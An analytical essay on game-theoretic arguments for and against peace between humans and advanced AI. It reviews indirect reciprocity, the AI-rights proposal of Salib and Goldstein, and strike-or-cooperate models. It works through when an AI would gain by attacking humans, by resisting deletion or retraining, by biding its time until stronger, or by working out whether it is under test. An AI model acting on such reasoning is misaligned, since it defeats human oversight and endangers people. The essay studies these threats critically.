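If stronger civilisations don't count animals as beings that can be wronged, they might not count humans either. Suppose everyone agrees that the rule covers only civilisations above some threshold of power, and that humans fall below it. An AI just above the threshold can act selfishly towards us and keep its good reputation, for an expected total of 3 + 2p. If the rule covered us too, the AI would expect only 2 + 2p. The rule with a threshold is subgame-perfect under the same conditions as the rule without one (own working), and the AI would prefer it.

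Optimists reply that a stronger AI could always raise the threshold of power above which others are spared, so nobody is safe unless the rule covers everyone. This worry is fair if thresholds tend to move. But if everyone expects the threshold to stay where it is, a civilisation that ignored it would lose its good reputation, so an AI above the threshold has no need to protect those below it.

### What the stronger civilisation has to know

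The results for the leading eight assume that everyone knows and agrees on everyone else's reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues allow for errors, but only errors that the whole community shares. For the simpler norms among the eight, under which only the action and the recipient's reputation matter, they show that a good reputation is worth exactly one extra benefit b in the long run. If the community assigns the wrong reputation with probability μ, helping someone in good standing is worthwhile when (1 − 2μ)b is greater than c (own working, from their formula). In the chain of civilisations, b is 2, c is 1 and the benefit comes with probability p. So p has to be at least 0.625 if the community is wrong one time in ten, and 1 if it is wrong one time in four (own working).

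Disagreement about players' reputations damages cooperation more than shared error does. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated populations of 50 players. Each player kept private opinions of the others, saw 90 per cent of their interactions and misread 5 per cent of those. The benefit of help was five times its cost. Players could follow one of the "leading eight" strategies, always help or never help, and tended to copy whoever was doing well.

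Four of the leading eight norms were each in use less than 1 per cent of the time. A fifth survived half the time, but its followers had come to think badly of everyone and never helped. Only consistent standing was in use most of the time, and even where it was common, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent. The trouble often began when one player wrongly thought badly of someone and refused to help them. Onlookers who knew of no reason for the refusal would then think badly of the player who refused. Rating others on a scale, instead of as good or bad, may help, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. Civilisations that meet rarely and across great distances would still find it much harder than villagers do to agree on who deserves what.

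They would also need long records. Suppose E discovers that D was selfish to C. D was justified if C was in bad standing, which depends on how C treated B, and so on back to the last act of kindness. In an unbroken run of selfish acts, the first is a wrong, the second is a just punishment, the third is a wrong because its victim had only punished, and so on. If E misses the first act, it misjudges every later one (own working).

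The arrangement fails if records have limited length. If each civilisation can see only the last ten acts, its successor won't see the oldest of them. That act can't affect how the successor treats the civilisation, so the civilisation has no reason to take it into account. But if everyone ignores the tenth and oldest act, the same reasoning applies to the ninth, and so on until everyone ignores the entire record and acts selfishly. The only exceptions are an exact tie, with p at 1/2, or choosing at random (own working).

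Economists have found the same thing in models where each generation supports the one before it and hopes for support from the next. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, proved that even mild limits on what people know about the past rule out support in any equilibrium without random choices. Equilibria with random choices can sustain support, but not if people's preferences vary slightly. Yoon (2001), in *An anti-folk theorem in overlapping generations games with limited observability*, found that in certain games cooperation can't last if newcomers see only recent history.

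A trustworthy label of "good standing" or "bad standing" could replace the full record. But someone would have to keep the labels up to date, and an AI that had harmed its makers would have a strong reason to forge one or destroy the evidence.

### Would the stronger party bother to punish?

A stronger civilisation gives an AI a reason to be kind only if that civilisation treats the kind better than the selfish. If the civilisation is kind to everyone or selfish to everyone, the AI's behaviour won't change how it is treated.

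*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) studies a similar game. Each player has one chance to harm another for private gain, and later players can punish those who do. Altruistic players are less tempted to do harm, but they are also less willing to punish it, so the others must threaten to harm them if they refuse. Under fairly general conditions, too much altruism makes it impossible to prevent all harm. Highly altruistic beings, the ones we would most like an AI to meet, may therefore be poor at deterring it.

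Optimists sometimes appeal to superrationality instead of punishment, but that argument works only if the AI believes that a being it has never met will make the same choice it does.

### Nobody can be sure of being the strongest

A civilisation that knows it is the strongest has no reason to be kind. The optimist who devised the game accepts this and requires every civilisation to be uncertain whether a stronger one exists. But p must also be at least 1/2 at every level. Suppose everyone knows that a civilisation at some level of power would put its own p at only 0.4. It will be selfish whatever the civilisation below it has done. The civilisation below therefore gains nothing by being kind, and the same is true of each weaker one, down to the AI deciding what to do about us (own working).

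To choose a value for p, some optimists appeal to the principle that we should assume we are typical. They say a new AI is unlikely to be the strongest thing in a universe nearly 14 billion years old, where others have had far longer to grow.

If we take the principle literally and treat strength as random, a civilisation that has met one weaker civilisation should think there is only a one-third chance that the next will be stronger than itself, since each of the three is equally likely to be the strongest. It would have to expect at least two more meetings for its chance of meeting a stronger one to reach one half (own working). An AI that saw no sign of anyone else might reasonably doubt that it would have even one more meeting.

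### From "better for everyone" to "most likely"

Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium, so optimists need a reason to expect the cooperative one. They argue that once enough players change their strategy, others adapt, so the players will most likely move to the equilibrium that is better for all of them. One of the theories offered in support is Bayesian fictitious play, in which players form beliefs about others from their observed behavior and choose the best reply.

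But adaptation can lead players to either kindness or selfishness. If a share x of stronger civilisations reward kindness and the rest are always selfish, being kind is worthwhile only if px is at least 1/2. With p at 0.8, x has to be at least 62.5 per cent (own working). Below that, players who adapt learn to be selfish. The further claim that it is already in our interest to adopt the kind strategy is likewise true only if enough others will have adopted it by the time we meet them. People in the laboratory had many games to learn from, but a civilisation may find out only once how the strong will treat it, when it is too late to change its record.

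The kind equilibrium isn't better for everyone, either. If there is a strongest civilisation, it gets 2 instead of 3. Most players want the arrangement to succeed, but the strongest would be better off if it failed and has the most power to prevent it.

### Lions and dragons

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic of the argument imagined lions telling gazelles that cooperation is optimal, since everyone would save energy if the gazelles handed over their least popular member. The gazelles agree, the lions multiply, and soon there are no gazelles left. A defender of the argument replied that this would be submission, and that real cooperation would let the gazelles refuse a deal that led to their extinction. The defender added that lions also face dragons that can kill them, so a rational lion should join the largest alliance it can find, which is the one that protects the weak.

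The critic answered that the lions see no dragons, only a big, empty universe. Some lions might believe in dragons anyway, but the others would eat more gazelles and leave more offspring. The critic added that someone might eventually punish the lions, but that this would not help the gazelles if they were already extinct.

The best reply to this is that sparing humans could be a form of insurance. Ryo, in *All of Ryo's Comments + Replies*, asks whether an AI would really lose much by keeping humans in a small "island", compared with the risk of facing a vengeful alliance. In the chain of civilisations, a civilisation gave up half as much by being kind as it could gain in return, which is why p had to be so high. Suppose instead that the AI would lose a thousand times as much by being destroyed as by sparing humans. Sparing them is then worthwhile if it reduces the AI's chance of destruction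 by more than a tenth of a percentage point (own working), so an AI could choose to do so even if it thought dragons very unlikely.

This is much more persuasive than the original game, but it assumes that sparing the weak makes destruction less likely. Another critic in the discussion imagined two civilisations with the same starting point, one that used resources to accommodate weaker allies and one that seized whatever it could, and couldn't tell which would win when they met. If the second would win, sparing the weak makes destruction more likely. Alliances also take resources to form and maintain, and including humans might take more than they could ever contribute. The defender answered that the alliance could at first put nearly everything into growth and defence and very little into those it protected.

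If other civilisations are rare, an AI has few weak neighbours to accommodate, so being kind to them requires little sacrifice, but it also has less reason to fear meeting a stronger one. Distance also matters if the AI cares less about the far future, because more distant civilisations would take longer to meet. An AI that gave each year 1 per cent less weight than the year before would give a meeting 69 years away half its full weight, and one 1,000 years away about 1/23,000 (own working).

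Even an AI that spared humans for fear of someone stronger might do as little for them as possible. Ryo accepts that an AI in doubt might not cooperate fully, leaving humans with neither an apocalypse nor a utopia. Being left a small island would be far better than extinction, but most people hope for more than that when they hope AI will cooperate with us.

### A tournament with avengers

One supporter of this kind of argument has tested it with a modified repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players' points are also their power, which affects the payoffs, and a player whose points fall to zero dies. Anyone who defects first against a player who isn't an aggressor gets an "aggressor" label that everyone can see. Three of the strategies are:

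- Opportunist, which defects against weaker players and plays tit for tat with the rest.
- Enforcer, which plays tit for tat but opens with defection against known aggressors.
- Avenger, which plays grim trigger and also retaliates against known aggressors, even if they have attacked only other players.

In the standard set-up, 60 of the 150 players never defect first against a non-aggressor. On average, about 25 per cent of these survive to round 200, compared with less than 1 per cent of the others. When 50 Avengers face 50 Opportunists, half the Avengers survive on average and none of the Opportunists do. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist is sometimes the only survivor, and Enforcers alone don't prevent this.

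The results held up well when alliances replaced the universal label and when the players mistook the victim for the attacker half the time. So if enough players of comparable strength will punish attacks on others, preying on the weak can be a losing strategy even when the attacker can kill.

But the simulation assumes that avengers exist, which is what the argument has to establish. It doesn't test whether a player would gain by leaving the avenging to others, the question that undermined the chain of civilisations. An AI would also have to believe that it was in such a population, and the first AI to overtake humanity might find no avengers. And three-quarters of the cooperative players died, so being on the winning side didn't guarantee survival.

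*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, a more systematic study, reached a gloomier conclusion. It combined evolutionary game theory with simulations and found that differences in power are bad for the evolution of cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game (also called chicken). It covers direct reciprocity, without third parties who punish on others' behalf, so the two results may both be right. Together they suggest that the weak depend heavily on outsiders who are willing to intervene.

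### If the AI might be under test

In the simulation version of the argument, the stronger party is whoever is testing the AI. RogueAI (2019), in *Is the Best Strategy for A.I. Cooperation?*, points out that an AI knows it is artificial and that it makes sense to test an AI in a simulated world before releasing it into the real one. An AI that wants to survive, and thinks it may well be in such a test, should avoid antagonising the testers. Unlike dragons, they have an obvious reason to exist and to care how the AI treats people.

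Suppose that an AI could betray humans who trust it, and that the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating would get it 3 whether or not it is in a test. Betrayal would get it 5 in the real world but 0 in a test, because the testers would switch it off. Cooperating is therefore better if the AI thinks the chance that it is in a test is above 40 per cent (own working).

That assumes the testers let a cooperative AI keep running. RogueAI makes an exception for an AI that expects cooperation to lead to its destruction, and in many tests the testers may switch the program off whatever it did. If an AI that passes has only a one in ten chance of being kept running, it loses little by failing, and cooperation is better only if the chance that it is in a test is above 87 per cent (own calculation). An AI that cares about something other than its own survival may also choose differently, as several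 people pointed out in reply to RogueAI. For example, it might be reckless or find existence painful.

RogueAI doesn't see how an AI could find out whether it was in a simulation. One reply was that an AI with access to most human knowledge might well be able to. It wouldn't need to be certain. An AI that began 90 per cent sure it was in a test would fall below the 40 per cent threshold after seeing evidence 14 times as likely in the real world as in a test (own working). A copy of the internet, or years of detailed history that no tester would have the resources to invent, might be strong enough evidence.

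RogueAI allows a second exception for an AI that thinks its creators are on a morally dangerous path. The AI might believe its conscience is being tested and conclude that turning on them is the right answer. To pass a test, an AI has to guess what the testers want, and a wrong guess could be as bad for the humans it is dealing with as indifference. Testers can help by stating clearly what they expect and by making tests hard to tell from the real world, so that an AI that behaves well only when watched never becomes confident that nobody is watching.

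## Can legal rights and trade make peace between humans and AI an equilibrium?

Humans can pass laws that reward an AI for treating them well, without waiting for a stronger civilisation to do so. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that under present law attack, rather than cooperation, is the dominant strategy for both humans and AI, and that trade could change this.

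### Why they think attack is dominant now

Their argument concerns an AI that has goals humans don't share, can reason strategically and is moderately powerful. An AI is moderately powerful in their sense if it has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but all-out conflict would be risky for it.

The law treats such an AI as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has a reason to delete or retrain the first. The AI can't achieve its goals if that happens, so it has a reason to resist, and it can expect governments to side with the owner. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own projects. The payoffs, with the humans' first, are:

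| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore the AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is our usual table multiplied by a thousand, with attacking as defection. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, that striking first is better than defending, and that war is most destructive when both sides attack. They say only the order of the payoffs matters here, not the exact numbers.

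The order of these payoffs is an assumption. If fighting destroyed so much that a lone attacker ended up with less than 3,000, mutual peace would be an equilibrium without any change in the law. Salib and Goldstein accept that one could model the situation as a stag hunt or as chicken instead, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. Their model therefore shows what would follow from these payoffs, but not that humans and AI will face them.

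It also treats humanity as one player, although a single company may decide whether to shut down an AI. As they point out, the company would get most of the benefit of a shutdown, while the AI's retaliation could harm everyone. The company may therefore be more willing to attack than humanity as a whole would want.

### Why a right not to be harmed might fail

Fines can make cooperation dominant, but an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has little to fear from a fine. Humans could instead give it something to lose, such as a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Its owner could still make it work nearly all the time for human purposes, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. The payoffs would then be:

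| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit the AI** | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| **Humans ignore the AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Exploitation is the dominant strategy for humans, and the AI's best reply is to obey, because that earns it 1,500 instead of 1,000. This is the only equilibrium, and both sides do better than they would in a war. But the peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it would earn 5,000 by attacking them and 3,000 by staying peaceful.

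The arrangement also works only for some payoffs. The right transfers 1,500 from humans to the AI. The transfer has to be more than 1,000, or the AI will prefer to fight, and less than 2,000, or humans will prefer to leave the AI alone. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would meet both conditions. Salib and Goldstein correctly conclude that such rights could not then produce a safe equilibrium, but war wouldn't be certain either, whereas both sides always attack in the original game. With a transfer of 1,500, the players would have to choose at random, with humans exploiting the AI about two-thirds of the time and the AI attacking about one-third of the time (own working).

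Their other objection is that an AI wouldn't believe the promise. Humans lose whatever the right gives to the AI, so they would be tempted to withdraw the right later. If humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they might also prefer to fight while they still had the advantage.

### What a contract changes

Trade also begins as a prisoner's dilemma. A buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and a seller by taking the money without delivering. Salib and Goldstein give the payoffs as 5, 3, 1 and 0.

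Now suppose a court makes anyone who breaks the contract pay damages. If only one party performs, each ends up with 2 after damages and legal costs. Performing then earns 3 instead of 2 when the other side performs, and 2 instead of 1 when it doesn't. Keeping the contract is therefore strictly dominant (own working), but this result applies to honouring a contract, not to refraining from war.

The court doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it gives a remedy with probability e, and otherwise leaves the cheat with a payoff of 5 and the victim with 0. Performing the contract is then the dominant strategy when e is above two-thirds. But like a fine, the remedy must bind both sides. Otherwise, an AI that expected humans to take delivery and refuse to pay wouldn't deliver (own working).

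Humans and an AI couldn't secure peace just by signing a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce the contract and nobody to bring a case. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many ordinary bargains. For example, humans might give an AI computing power to use as it liked in return for designing a vaccine.

The AI would need property rights as well, since otherwise somebody could confiscate its earnings. It would also need to be able to sue people who damaged it, since otherwise they could dictate the terms of a bargain by threatening to destroy the AI. Rights to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private would probably make humans less safe, they argue, because such rights could help the AI gain power unnoticed.

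### Peace as one equilibrium of two

The full model combines trade with the option to attack. In each round, the two sides either trade, which earns each of them 3, or attack, which ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001 from trade, slightly more than a lone attacker would get. In the long run, the choice looks like this:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
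| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein's model supports their claim that, with contract rights, the game between humans and AI is a stag hunt, in which long-run trade and mutual attack are both equilibria. It does not support their earlier statement that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, because in their table, against an attacker, attacking earns 1,000 and trading earns nothing.

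They also claim that rights would make conflict less likely. This follows easily from their assumption that war is practically certain without rights, since any chance of peace would then be an improvement. The size of the improvement depends on which equilibrium the players would choose.

They expect the players to choose trade, because it is worth much more than attacking and is also risk dominant. But trade isn't risk dominant if it is worth just over 5,000 to each side. Attacking someone who is equally likely to attack or trade is worth 3,000 on average, so trade has to be worth more than 6,000 to each side, which takes over 2,000 rounds. If trade is worth V, it is the better choice only for a player who believes that the other will trade with probability at least 1,000/(V − 4,000). That is 99.9 per cent when V is 5,001, 50 per cent when V is 6,000 and 10 per cent when V is 14,000 (own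 working).

### How much the future has to count

The figure of 1,667 rounds is calculated without discounting future payoffs. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of rounds needed, but if the players discount heavily enough, no number of rounds will suffice. If δ is 0.999, for example, endless trade is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a lone attack. For trade to be worth as much as a lone attack, δ must be at least 0.9994, and for it to be risk dominant, δ must be above 0.9995 (own working).

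How demanding this condition is depends on how often the two sides trade and how much they gain. If they trade once a day and value future gains as much as present ones, a δ of 0.9994 allows for about a 20 per cent chance each year that the relationship will end. If they trade once a week, it allows for only about 3 per cent. But if each round were worth 500 instead of 3, a δ of 0.9 would be enough (own working). The article's scenario involves billions of contracts, so the gains could be large, but we would need an estimate of how large they are relative to what an AI could seize.

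The appendix proves the result for a game of exactly three rounds, and the proof depends on the odd assumption that a lone attacker ends up with 10 in total, however much it has already earned. Its victim ends up with 0, and if both players attack, each ends up with 2. Honouring contracts earns each player 4 a round, or 12 over the game. Cooperation normally breaks down in games with a known end, but it doesn't here, because a player that attacks alone in the last round ends up with 10 instead of 12.

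If attackers instead kept their earlier gains, attacking in the last round would bring the total to 18. Both players would then attack in the last round and, by backward induction, in the first (own working). Letting attackers keep their gains seems the more natural assumption, since an AI that had spent its earnings on its own projects would usually keep the results.

The appendix also calls cooperation the only risk-dominant equilibrium. But against a player equally likely to attack or cooperate, either choice earns 6 on average, so the two equilibria tie (own working). A long future of trade could still support peace, but these problems mean that the case for it depends on a relationship with no known end and a high δ, as in other repeated games. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that the number of rounds must not be fixed in advance.

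### What law can do in a stag hunt

Salib and Goldstein argue that judges, police and companies generally follow written law, and that a judge would be unlikely to enforce an AI's contract on game-theoretic grounds alone. They are answering the possibility that governments would respond to the gains from trade whatever the law said, which they compare to the view of some international relations scholars that states obey international law only when it suits them.

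Even if law couldn't change the payoffs, an AI could learn from it what humans intend to do. This matters in a stag hunt, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. One proposal is therefore to grant AI systems rights early, before they are dangerous. This would be more convincing than a statement of intent, because humans would be giving up value they could have taken by force.

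Moving first is more useful here than it was for Hume's farmers, because in a stag hunt the second player does best by returning cooperation. But humans could repeal the law at any time, so the AI must believe humans will still be trading when it makes its choice. It might think humans trade with weak AI systems because it is profitable and safe, but would treat a dangerous one differently.

### If humans and AI already depend on each other

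The first powerful AI may already be part of the economy when it becomes able to attack. One extension of the model therefore lowers the payoff from attacking and raises the payoff from peace, to reflect what a war would destroy. It considers two degrees of economic integration. With moderate integration, the AI manages things like supply chains, but humans run the power plants and data centres. With deep integration, the AI also relies heavily on human labour and infrastructure, and humans have come to rely on the growth it brings. The humans' payoff comes first:

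| Outcome | Moderate integration | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 500, 500 | 500, 500 |
| Only humans attack | 3,000, 0 | 2,000, 0 |
| Only the AI attacks | 0, 4,000 | 0, 3,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,500, 3,500 | 4,000, 4,000 |

With moderate integration, humans would rather leave a peaceful AI alone, because that earns them 3,500 instead of 3,000. But the AI does better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. Humans can foresee this and attack too, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. For peace to be an equilibrium, interdependence must remove both sides' reasons to attack.

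With deep integration, neither side has a dominant strategy, and peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between attacking and ignoring. If humans attack with probability p, the AI's expected payoff is 500p + 3,000(1 − p) from attacking and 4,000(1 − p) from ignoring them. These are equal when p is 2/3. By the same calculation, humans are indifferent when the AI attacks with probability 0.8 (my calculation, which matches the extension's figures).

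The extension treats this as a pessimistic result, and it describes similar figures in a later game as a strong bias towards conflict. But the figures are thresholds for suspicion, not predictions of how often anyone will attack. The AI should leave humans alone as long as it thinks they are less than two-thirds likely to attack, and humans should leave the AI alone as long as they think it is less than 80 per cent likely to attack. If peace became worth 8,000 to humans, the AI's probability of attacking in the mixed equilibrium would rise to 92 per cent, even though humans would have more reason to keep the peace (own working).

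Peace is risk dominant with these numbers. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not, humans expect 2,000 from peace and 1,250 from attacking, while the AI expects 2,000 from peace and 1,750 from attacking (own working). The numbers are invented, so this is evidence only about the model.

The integration may also fade. In another version of the game, the human player is the laboratory that built the AI. While the AI needs the laboratory's computers and staff, its payoff is 1,500 from attacking a peaceful laboratory and 4,000 from mutual peace, so the game is a stag hunt. Once the AI can support itself, its payoff from attacking a peaceful laboratory rises to 5,000, and attack becomes its dominant strategy again.

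There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In a review of research on trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But none of these people could copy themselves or expected to manage without their trading partners soon, as AIs might.

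### Does peace need only a little repetition?

The extension mentions in passing that "even tiny continuation probabilities" can sustain cooperation. Whether this is true depends on the game. With deep integration, peace is already an equilibrium in a single round, so it needs no repetition. With moderate integration, grim trigger deters the AI if δ is at least 1/7 (about 0.14), which is fairly small. In the original game, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for our usual table, and that isn't tiny (own working).

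The remark may confuse δ with the doubt about the other player in Kreps and colleagues' model. That doubt can be tiny, but it doesn't follow that a tiny chance of another round is enough.

These thresholds also hold only if the victim of an attack survives to retaliate. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the purpose of an attack is to prevent retaliation permanently.

### A more complicated peace

In the most elaborate version of the extension, the players are a government and an AI, and each has a third option. The government can grant the AI computing power in stages and a minority share of political power, perhaps 15 per cent of legislative seats, while designing data centres to need human staff. The AI can make itself so useful and well connected that removing it would be damaging. If both choose their third option, each receives 4,800, which gives the highest combined payoff in the game.

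With the payoffs given, these options are weakly dominant for both sides (own working). Of all these games, this one comes closest to making peace with AI a dominant strategy. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, contrary to the claim in the extension. Against an attacker, each side earns 500 whether it attacks or chooses its third option, so neither gains by switching. If fighting back earned the AI 501 instead, its peaceful option would no longer be even weakly dominant (own working), and nobody could estimate the payoffs of such a conflict that precisely.

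The third option also benefits the AI in a way that might worry humans. If an AI was making sure that humans would lose too much by removing it, they might not be able to tell whether it was settling into a lasting partnership or preparing to attack once removal was impossible.

### Will humans have anything to sell?

Trade can't keep the peace if an AI wants nothing that humans can offer. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable even if AI were better at every job. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than others would.

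In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Doing her own taxes would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty and saves $200, even though she is twice as fast. An AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, so it could use all its computing power to find primes.

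An AI can copy itself, so it won't be short of time in the way that Alice is, but it may be short of computer chips or electricity. Salib and Goldstein say that which of these it lacks is crucial. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy might do better to seize the power supply and let them starve. A more capable AI might remove this conflict by building fusion reactors, but for peace to last until then, trade would still have to be more profitable for the AI than seizure.

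This problem isn't limited to energy, since humans also use land, water and materials that an AI might want. Comparative advantage shows that trading with somebody can be better than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than taking what they have. Suppose Alice could throw Betty out of her office without penalty and make $250 by renting it out. That is more than the $200 she saves by hiring Betty, so Betty's comparative advantage would not protect her (own working).

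Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Alice won't pay more for her tax return than it would cost her to do it herself. If she learned to do it in six minutes, she would pay at most $100, which might be less than Betty could live on. But if her time also became worth $10,000 an hour, she would pay up to $1,000 (own calculation). Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI would usually gain more from trade, because its time or computing power would be worth more. This is true only if the AI improves faster at the work it values most than at the work it might hire humans to do.

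### How would they divide the gains?

Even if both sides prefer peace to war, they still have to agree on how to divide the benefits of peace. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. War would be worth an expected 40 per cent to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40 per cent.

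If the AI's chance of winning were 90 per cent instead, war would be worth 72 per cent to the AI and 8 per cent to humans. Peace would still be possible, with humans getting anything between 8 and 28 per cent (own working), but they would have much less bargaining power.

The prospect of this change could cause a war. If humans could fight today for an expected 40 per cent, they might not want to wait for a share of at most 28 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this danger because it creates new wealth. It could, if it created enough. The total would have to grow by 43 per cent for a 28 per cent share to match 40 per cent of today's resources, and fivefold for an 8 per cent share to do so (own calculation, ignoring what humans gain in the meantime).

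Humans could also misuse their power. One reader asked why an AI should trust property rights more than a promise not to delete it, since humans could pass a law to confiscate its wealth. In the model, humans who did so would lose the future gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless.

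That gives humans a good reason to leave an AI some of the gains from trade, but not a fair share. If trade were worth 10,000 to an AI and a lone attack 5,000, humans could take up to half of the AI's gains before attacking became its better option (own working). As in other repeated games, peace is compatible with a very unequal division.

### Who would enforce the agreement?

When two companies have a dispute, the court is a third party, but in a dispute between humans and an AI, the judges, police and legislators would all belong to the human side. An AI would therefore have to trust humans to rule against themselves. Salib and Goldstein answer that law is slow to change and that officials tend to apply it, which would protect an AI in the short run. Over a longer period, their argument relies on humans' interest in continued trade.

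One proposal for keeping AI systems within the law is to make their rights conditional on duties. An AI might have to record how it uses computing power, share copies of its program with regulators and get human approval before improving itself. An AI with property and customers would have something to lose by breaking the rules, unlike one that expects to be deleted. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, since the AI might not have done any harm yet.

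Penalties work only while humans can impose them. Salib and Goldstein therefore also suggest an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack. In their original game, an AI would no longer gain by attacking peaceful humans if the attack had more than a 40 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing. But attacking would still be the dominant strategy for humans, so the AI would expect them to attack and would strike in self-defence (own working). A deterrent that only humans hold can't keep the peace by itself, because humans also need a reason not to attack, such as the gains from trade.

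The most serious objection is that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to win a war against humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase the danger by postponing a war until humans had no chance. They still think rights are more likely to help than harm, because in their model the alternative is an immediate war. Suppose humans would lose that war half the time, and a later one 90 per cent of the time. Granting rights would then reduce the chance of defeat only if a later war were less than about 56 per cent likely. If the chance of war without rights were only 50 per cent, the later war would have to be less than about 28 per cent likely (own working).

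## Does a repeated game describe an AI that could remove its human partners?

Grim trigger deters a player who will have to face the same partner again in the next round. An attack that leaves the victim unable to respond is different, because the attacker decides which round will be the last. For the equilibrium argument to give an AI a reason to cooperate, four things have to be true:

- The two sides will go on dealing with each other whatever the AI does now.
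- Humans can respond to a defection by making the AI worse off than if it had cooperated.
- Humans notice the defection in time to respond.
- The AI gains more from continued human help than it could get without humans.

All four plausibly hold for an AI that runs on its owner's computers and can't stop the owner from switching it off, but they become doubtful for an AI that is much stronger than its owner.

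### A strike that ends the game

Suppose that in each round an AI can either cooperate, which earns it 3, or strike. A strike succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, humans can no longer do anything to the AI, which earns E in that round and every later one. If it fails, the AI earns nothing from then on. The expected totals are (own working):

cooperating for ever: 3/(1 − δ)

striking: sE/(1 − δ).

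Striking is better if sE is greater than 3, so with E at 5, s has to be above 0.6. The continuation probability δ affects both totals equally and cancels out, so a longer future doesn't protect humans here. In the ordinary repeated game, a longer future discourages betrayal because a betrayal earns 5 once and 1 a round afterwards. A successful strike earns 5 in every round because it removes the people who would have punished it.

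The smallest s at which striking pays is 3/E, the AI's income from cooperating as a share of what it could have alone (own working):

| Income after removing humans (E) | Chance of success above which striking pays |
|---|---|
| 2.9 | Never pays |
| 3.3 | 91% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 30 | 10% |

If the AI gains more from keeping humans than from removing them, E is below 3 and the AI never strikes, even if it is certain to win. If removing humans would multiply its income by ten, a one in ten chance of winning is enough for it to strike.

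δ cancels only if the AI expects the same future with or without humans. Suppose it puts δ at 0.9 while humans are in charge, because they may replace it with a newer model, and at 0.95 once they are gone. With E at 5, striking then pays if s is above 0.3 instead of 0.6. But if the AI would soon break down without human engineers, so that δ falls to 0.8 after a successful strike, striking never pays (own working). The threat of replacement therefore makes an AI more dangerous in this model, and the need for maintenance makes it safer.

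Greater patience can even lead the AI to attack. Suppose the fighting lasts ten rounds, in which the AI earns nothing, and s is 0.9. An AI with a δ of 0.9 keeps the peace because it isn't willing to wait for the prize, while one with a δ of 0.99 attacks (own working). Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) showed a similar effect in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*. In their model of conflict over time, the players waste more when they value the future more, when resources can grow faster and when fighting is more effective.

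A patient AI may also wait for better odds. If s is 0.7 now and will be 0.9 from the next round on, an AI with a δ above one third cooperates now and strikes later (own working). Until then, it behaves as well as an AI that would never strike, so humans can learn little from its record about what it will do when it is stronger.

### Punishment that no longer hurts

A repeated game can fail to deter an AI from defecting even if the AI never destroys humanity, because the AI may do well enough without human help. In the usual payoff table, the worst that humans can do to a defector is hold it to 1 a round. If we call this minimum m, grim trigger deters the AI only if δ is at least 2/(5 − m). That threshold is 0.5 when m is 1, but it rises to 0.67 when m is 2 and to 0.8 when m is 2.5. Once m reaches 3, no δ below 1 is high enough, because the AI earns at least as much when humans refuse to deal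 with it as when they cooperate (own working).

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argues that reciprocity makes sense only while humans can benefit AIs, and that a far more capable AI would gain little from working with us. People, for comparison, often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return. AIs could still reciprocate with one another and leave humans "out in the cold".

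He thinks kinship wouldn't help us either, since we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs and would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Competition between groups also wouldn't help, because a group that includes humans would have to outperform a group made up only of AIs, so humans would again have to contribute something.

The comparison with ravens supports only part of the pessimists' case. An AI that no longer needed us might be as indifferent to us as we are to plankton. It would have a reason to harm us only if we occupied something it wanted, in which case E is above 3, or if it thought we might interfere with it.

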